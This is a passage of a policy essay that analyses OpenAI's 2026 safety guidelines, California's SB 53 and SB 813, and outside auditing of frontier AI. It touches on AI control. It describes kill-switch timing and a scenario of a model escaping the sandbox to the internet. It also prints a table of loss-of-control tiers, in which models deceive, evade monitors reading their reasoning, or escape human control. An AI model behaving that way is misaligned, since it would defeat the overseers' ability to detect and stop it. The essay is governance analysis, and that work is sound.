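As 卜 describes them, the guidelines set no level of risk below which a run may go ahead. They list what managers must examine and allow each of them to refuse a run, but give no criteria for when to refuse.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 goes a little further. It allows continued development and internal use of a model if the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels", and it defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. But it doesn't state what probability of such harm is acceptable, so readers can't tell whether a 1 in 1,000 chance during a training run would be too high. It also doesn't state which of its tiers of ability are acceptable with which safeguards, and leaves the decision to the company's "holistic judgment".

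### What reopens a case

The guidelines are more specific about what should stop a run after managers have approved it. Staff should have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if they discover something that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

An engineer who acknowledges an alert within the time limit prevents the automatic pause, and the run continues while someone investigates. The rule guards against alerts going unseen, but it needs a second time limit for deciding what an alert means, so that engineers don't acknowledge it and then put off the investigation.

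A failure can also affect other models, because developers use one model to generate training data for another or to grade its answers. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to be able to trace all such uses of a model that turns out to be misaligned, so it can remove the effects. Without records of these uses, managers would not know which other safety cases depended on the one that failed.

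After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause by changing parts of the training and seeing whether the misbehaviour disappears. OpenAI promises to publish the conclusions and to tell affected outsiders as soon as possible, but it makes no such promise about the safety cases or the dissent reports. The public would therefore learn most about the cases that failed. It is also unclear who may restart a paused run and whether restarting it requires a new dissent report.

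### From research to staff to the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes reviews at two later points, before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff and before it moves from staff to the public. Separate reviews make sense because each move removes part of the earlier argument for safety, so a good safety case for research could be nearly worthless for public release. In research, a model works in a sandbox with no live internet connection. Employees need a model that can reach their files and tools, so its safety depends more on alignment tests and close monitoring. Public release adds a very large number of users, some of whom will try to misuse the model.

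OpenAI can now cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This is a clear improvement on the mechanism that failed in September, and anyone with access can test it. But the 35 seconds begin only when the order is given. If monitoring takes ten minutes to notice an escape and a manager takes five more to decide, the model has more than 15 minutes before its output is cut off.

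### What SB 53 requires

OpenAI wrote all of these rules itself, but since January 2026 California has had a law that can make some of a developer's promises binding. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies most strictly to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it reduces catastrophic risks, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. The law lets each developer choose its own thresholds.

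The developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

OpenAI published its framework under this law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May. The training guidelines came out four months later as a separate document, so a manager who let a training run continue without a dissent report would not breach the framework by doing so. If OpenAI adds the guidelines to the framework, skipping the report could cost it up to $1 million. That would make the promise more credible to outsiders, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to leave the guidelines out.

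### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times. The framework describes tiers of risk, but OpenAI had published no tier for any major model released since May: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the documents accompanying these models didn't mention the tiers.

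OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it described the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. It had rated Astra "Critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks under the older framework.

The strength of the complaint depends on what OpenAI had promised. The framework does not explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model, and it commits OpenAI to using tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable". But it states, without that qualification, that in deciding whether to accept the remaining risk "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". It also commits OpenAI to recording the results of its assessments in the reports that California requires.

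OpenAI seems to have departed from its framework unless it reviewed the tiers before releasing Astra, in which case it should have had results to summarise in public. Its best defence is that the Preparedness ratings are the same assessment under different names, which is plausible for cyberattacks because "Critical" looks much like the top tier. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI could instead say that it had never defined the tiers and had called its approach exploratory.

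Neither answer works for loss of control. The older framework has no such category, as the Midas Project pointed out, and the newer one defines three tiers:

| Tier | Ability at tasks | Ability to evade oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks, but below the level of human experts | Deceives only in narrow situations, when heavily prompted |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex projects | Reliably avoids detection, even by people or software reading its reasoning |
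| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control |

OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory too, but it did define them, and a rating for Astra would have been important because a second-tier model's ability to evade monitoring would undercut any safety case that relied on monitoring it. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI rated Astra below that tier or didn't rate it.

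### Does the law test the argument or only consistency with it?

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". If one developer promises to test for ten dangers before each release and tests for nine, while another promises to test for three and does so, only the first has broken its promise, even though it tested for three times as many dangers. A lawyer advising either company would recommend promising less, or adding phrases such as "where appropriate and practicable".

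The law goes somewhat beyond consistency by also forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that followed its framework perfectly would still violate the law if it announced that its model couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon when its own tests showed that it could. But an honest developer with a badly argued safety case does not violate this rule. The Attorney General could use the law against a developer that skipped a step or lied about a result, but not simply because the evidence was too weak for the conclusion.

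The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have let a court examine the safety argument itself. Governor Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

Even a test of consistency has some value. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had to put its tiers in writing, and a missing rating is much easier to prove than a bad argument. The test is also a little like an assessor's first look at a safety case, when missing pieces are a reason to send it back. But in California nobody then has to judge whether a complete case is convincing.

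### Two laws about auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that may produce people able to do that. AB 1405 concerns the registration of AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarised the bill in March, before the final amendments. That version would have required auditors to enrol with the state and follow industry standards, and would have banned conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure of what they learned. It would also have made the Government Operations Agency responsible for handling reports of misconduct. The Omidyar Network (2026), which supported both bills, called them complementary.

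SB 813 creates a further status for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk, whom it calls "independent verification organizations". The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. It must consider whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable measures and methods;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
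- manages conflicts of interest;
- is free of the assessed company's control when it reaches conclusions.

The company may pay for its assessment at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example if it misrepresents facts in an audit report. Designated organisations report to the agency and the legislature each year on their methods and funding. They must describe and justify any redactions as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

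These requirements mostly concern the assessor. The legislature did not decide how good a safety argument must be to deserve a favourable assessment, and each applicant proposes its own methods, so two organisations might approve cases of very different quality. The agency must align its criteria with existing auditing standards where practicable, partly to make results comparable. It must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

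An earlier draft of California's law went further towards ranking AI systems. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a new commission would have written "minimum" standards for complying with the law and "advanced" standards for systems that substantially exceed its requirements. Buyers could have used these two levels to compare models. The final text includes neither the commission nor the two levels.

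### What a favourable assessment is worth in court

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that the first version of the bill would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by models that an approved private body had certified. Certification would have blocked a victim's lawsuit even if new evidence showed that the certifier was wrong, so the legislature would in effect have treated a defeasible argument as final.

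Under the law as enacted, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A jury can give it some weight, and the victim can argue that the auditor missed something. The wording covers any audit done to the standard, so a victim could also cite one that went badly. Failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a developer liable. The state doesn't endorse any model, and no developer has to hire an assessor. Sen. McNerney's office says the framework is voluntary and starts on 1 January.

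A jury should give a favourable audit less weight the more often careless developers pass. Suppose jurors initially think a developer is as likely to have been careless as careful, and that auditors approve 95 per cent of careful developers and 40 per cent of careless ones. A favourable audit then lowers the chance that the developer was careless from 50 to about 30 per cent (0.40 / 1.35).

But SB 813 doesn't stop a developer from hiring a second assessor if the first is critical. If a careless developer can try five assessors whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one approves is 92 per cent (1 − 0.6⁵). Nearly every careful developer would also get an approval, so showing the jury one favourable audit would lower the chance that the developer was careless only to about 48 per cent. The ban on fees that depend on results doesn't prevent this. The agency could reduce the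 problem by making organisations list in their annual reports every assessment they began, including those the client never used.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors on 22 September, without waiting for California's criteria. Constantin (2026) summarises them in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Each safety case has to state its assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risk. OpenAI wants outsiders to assess these cases at every stage from training to release, with different organisations taking the parts they know best. They would check the evidence, whether the team kept to the conditions of the case, and whether training rewards deception. The check on conditions resembles the one in California's law, SB 53, which leaves out the check on evidence.

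Developers would get time to fix problems before assessors publish, and could ask for redactions. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it also means the published assessment may describe a better system than the one the managers approved. METR avoided this problem with Anthropic by publishing reviews of both the original and the revised reports, and OpenAI's assessors could do the same.

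In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that each assessor's access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, disclosed that its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list.

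In the summer's incidents, two employees had seen the danger and said so in e-mails. If assessors had been able to talk to a random tenth of OpenAI's staff at the time, the chance of reaching at least one of those two would have been only 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²). The chance might have been higher if managers had picked the people who knew most about security, or lower if they had left out known critics. An employee whose warning has already been ignored may also be reluctant to repeat it with the company listening.

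OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and can use a set procedure to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said that they have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That access may be more useful than access to Slack for testing whether a sandbox can contain a model, but it is less useful for finding out whether managers listened to an employee who said the sandbox couldn't.

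The programme began soon after a dispute about contact with outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme, and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they deny. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to keep Altman's promise and feared that it would use their dismissal to end or narrow its work with outside auditors. OpenAI went ahead with a programme, so it did not end that work. But they also wrote that staff no longer knew what they could safely tell outside experts, and an approved list only partly solves that problem. OpenAI could let each assessor publish how many interviews and documents it asked for and how many the company refused, which would show readers how much access it had without revealing secrets.
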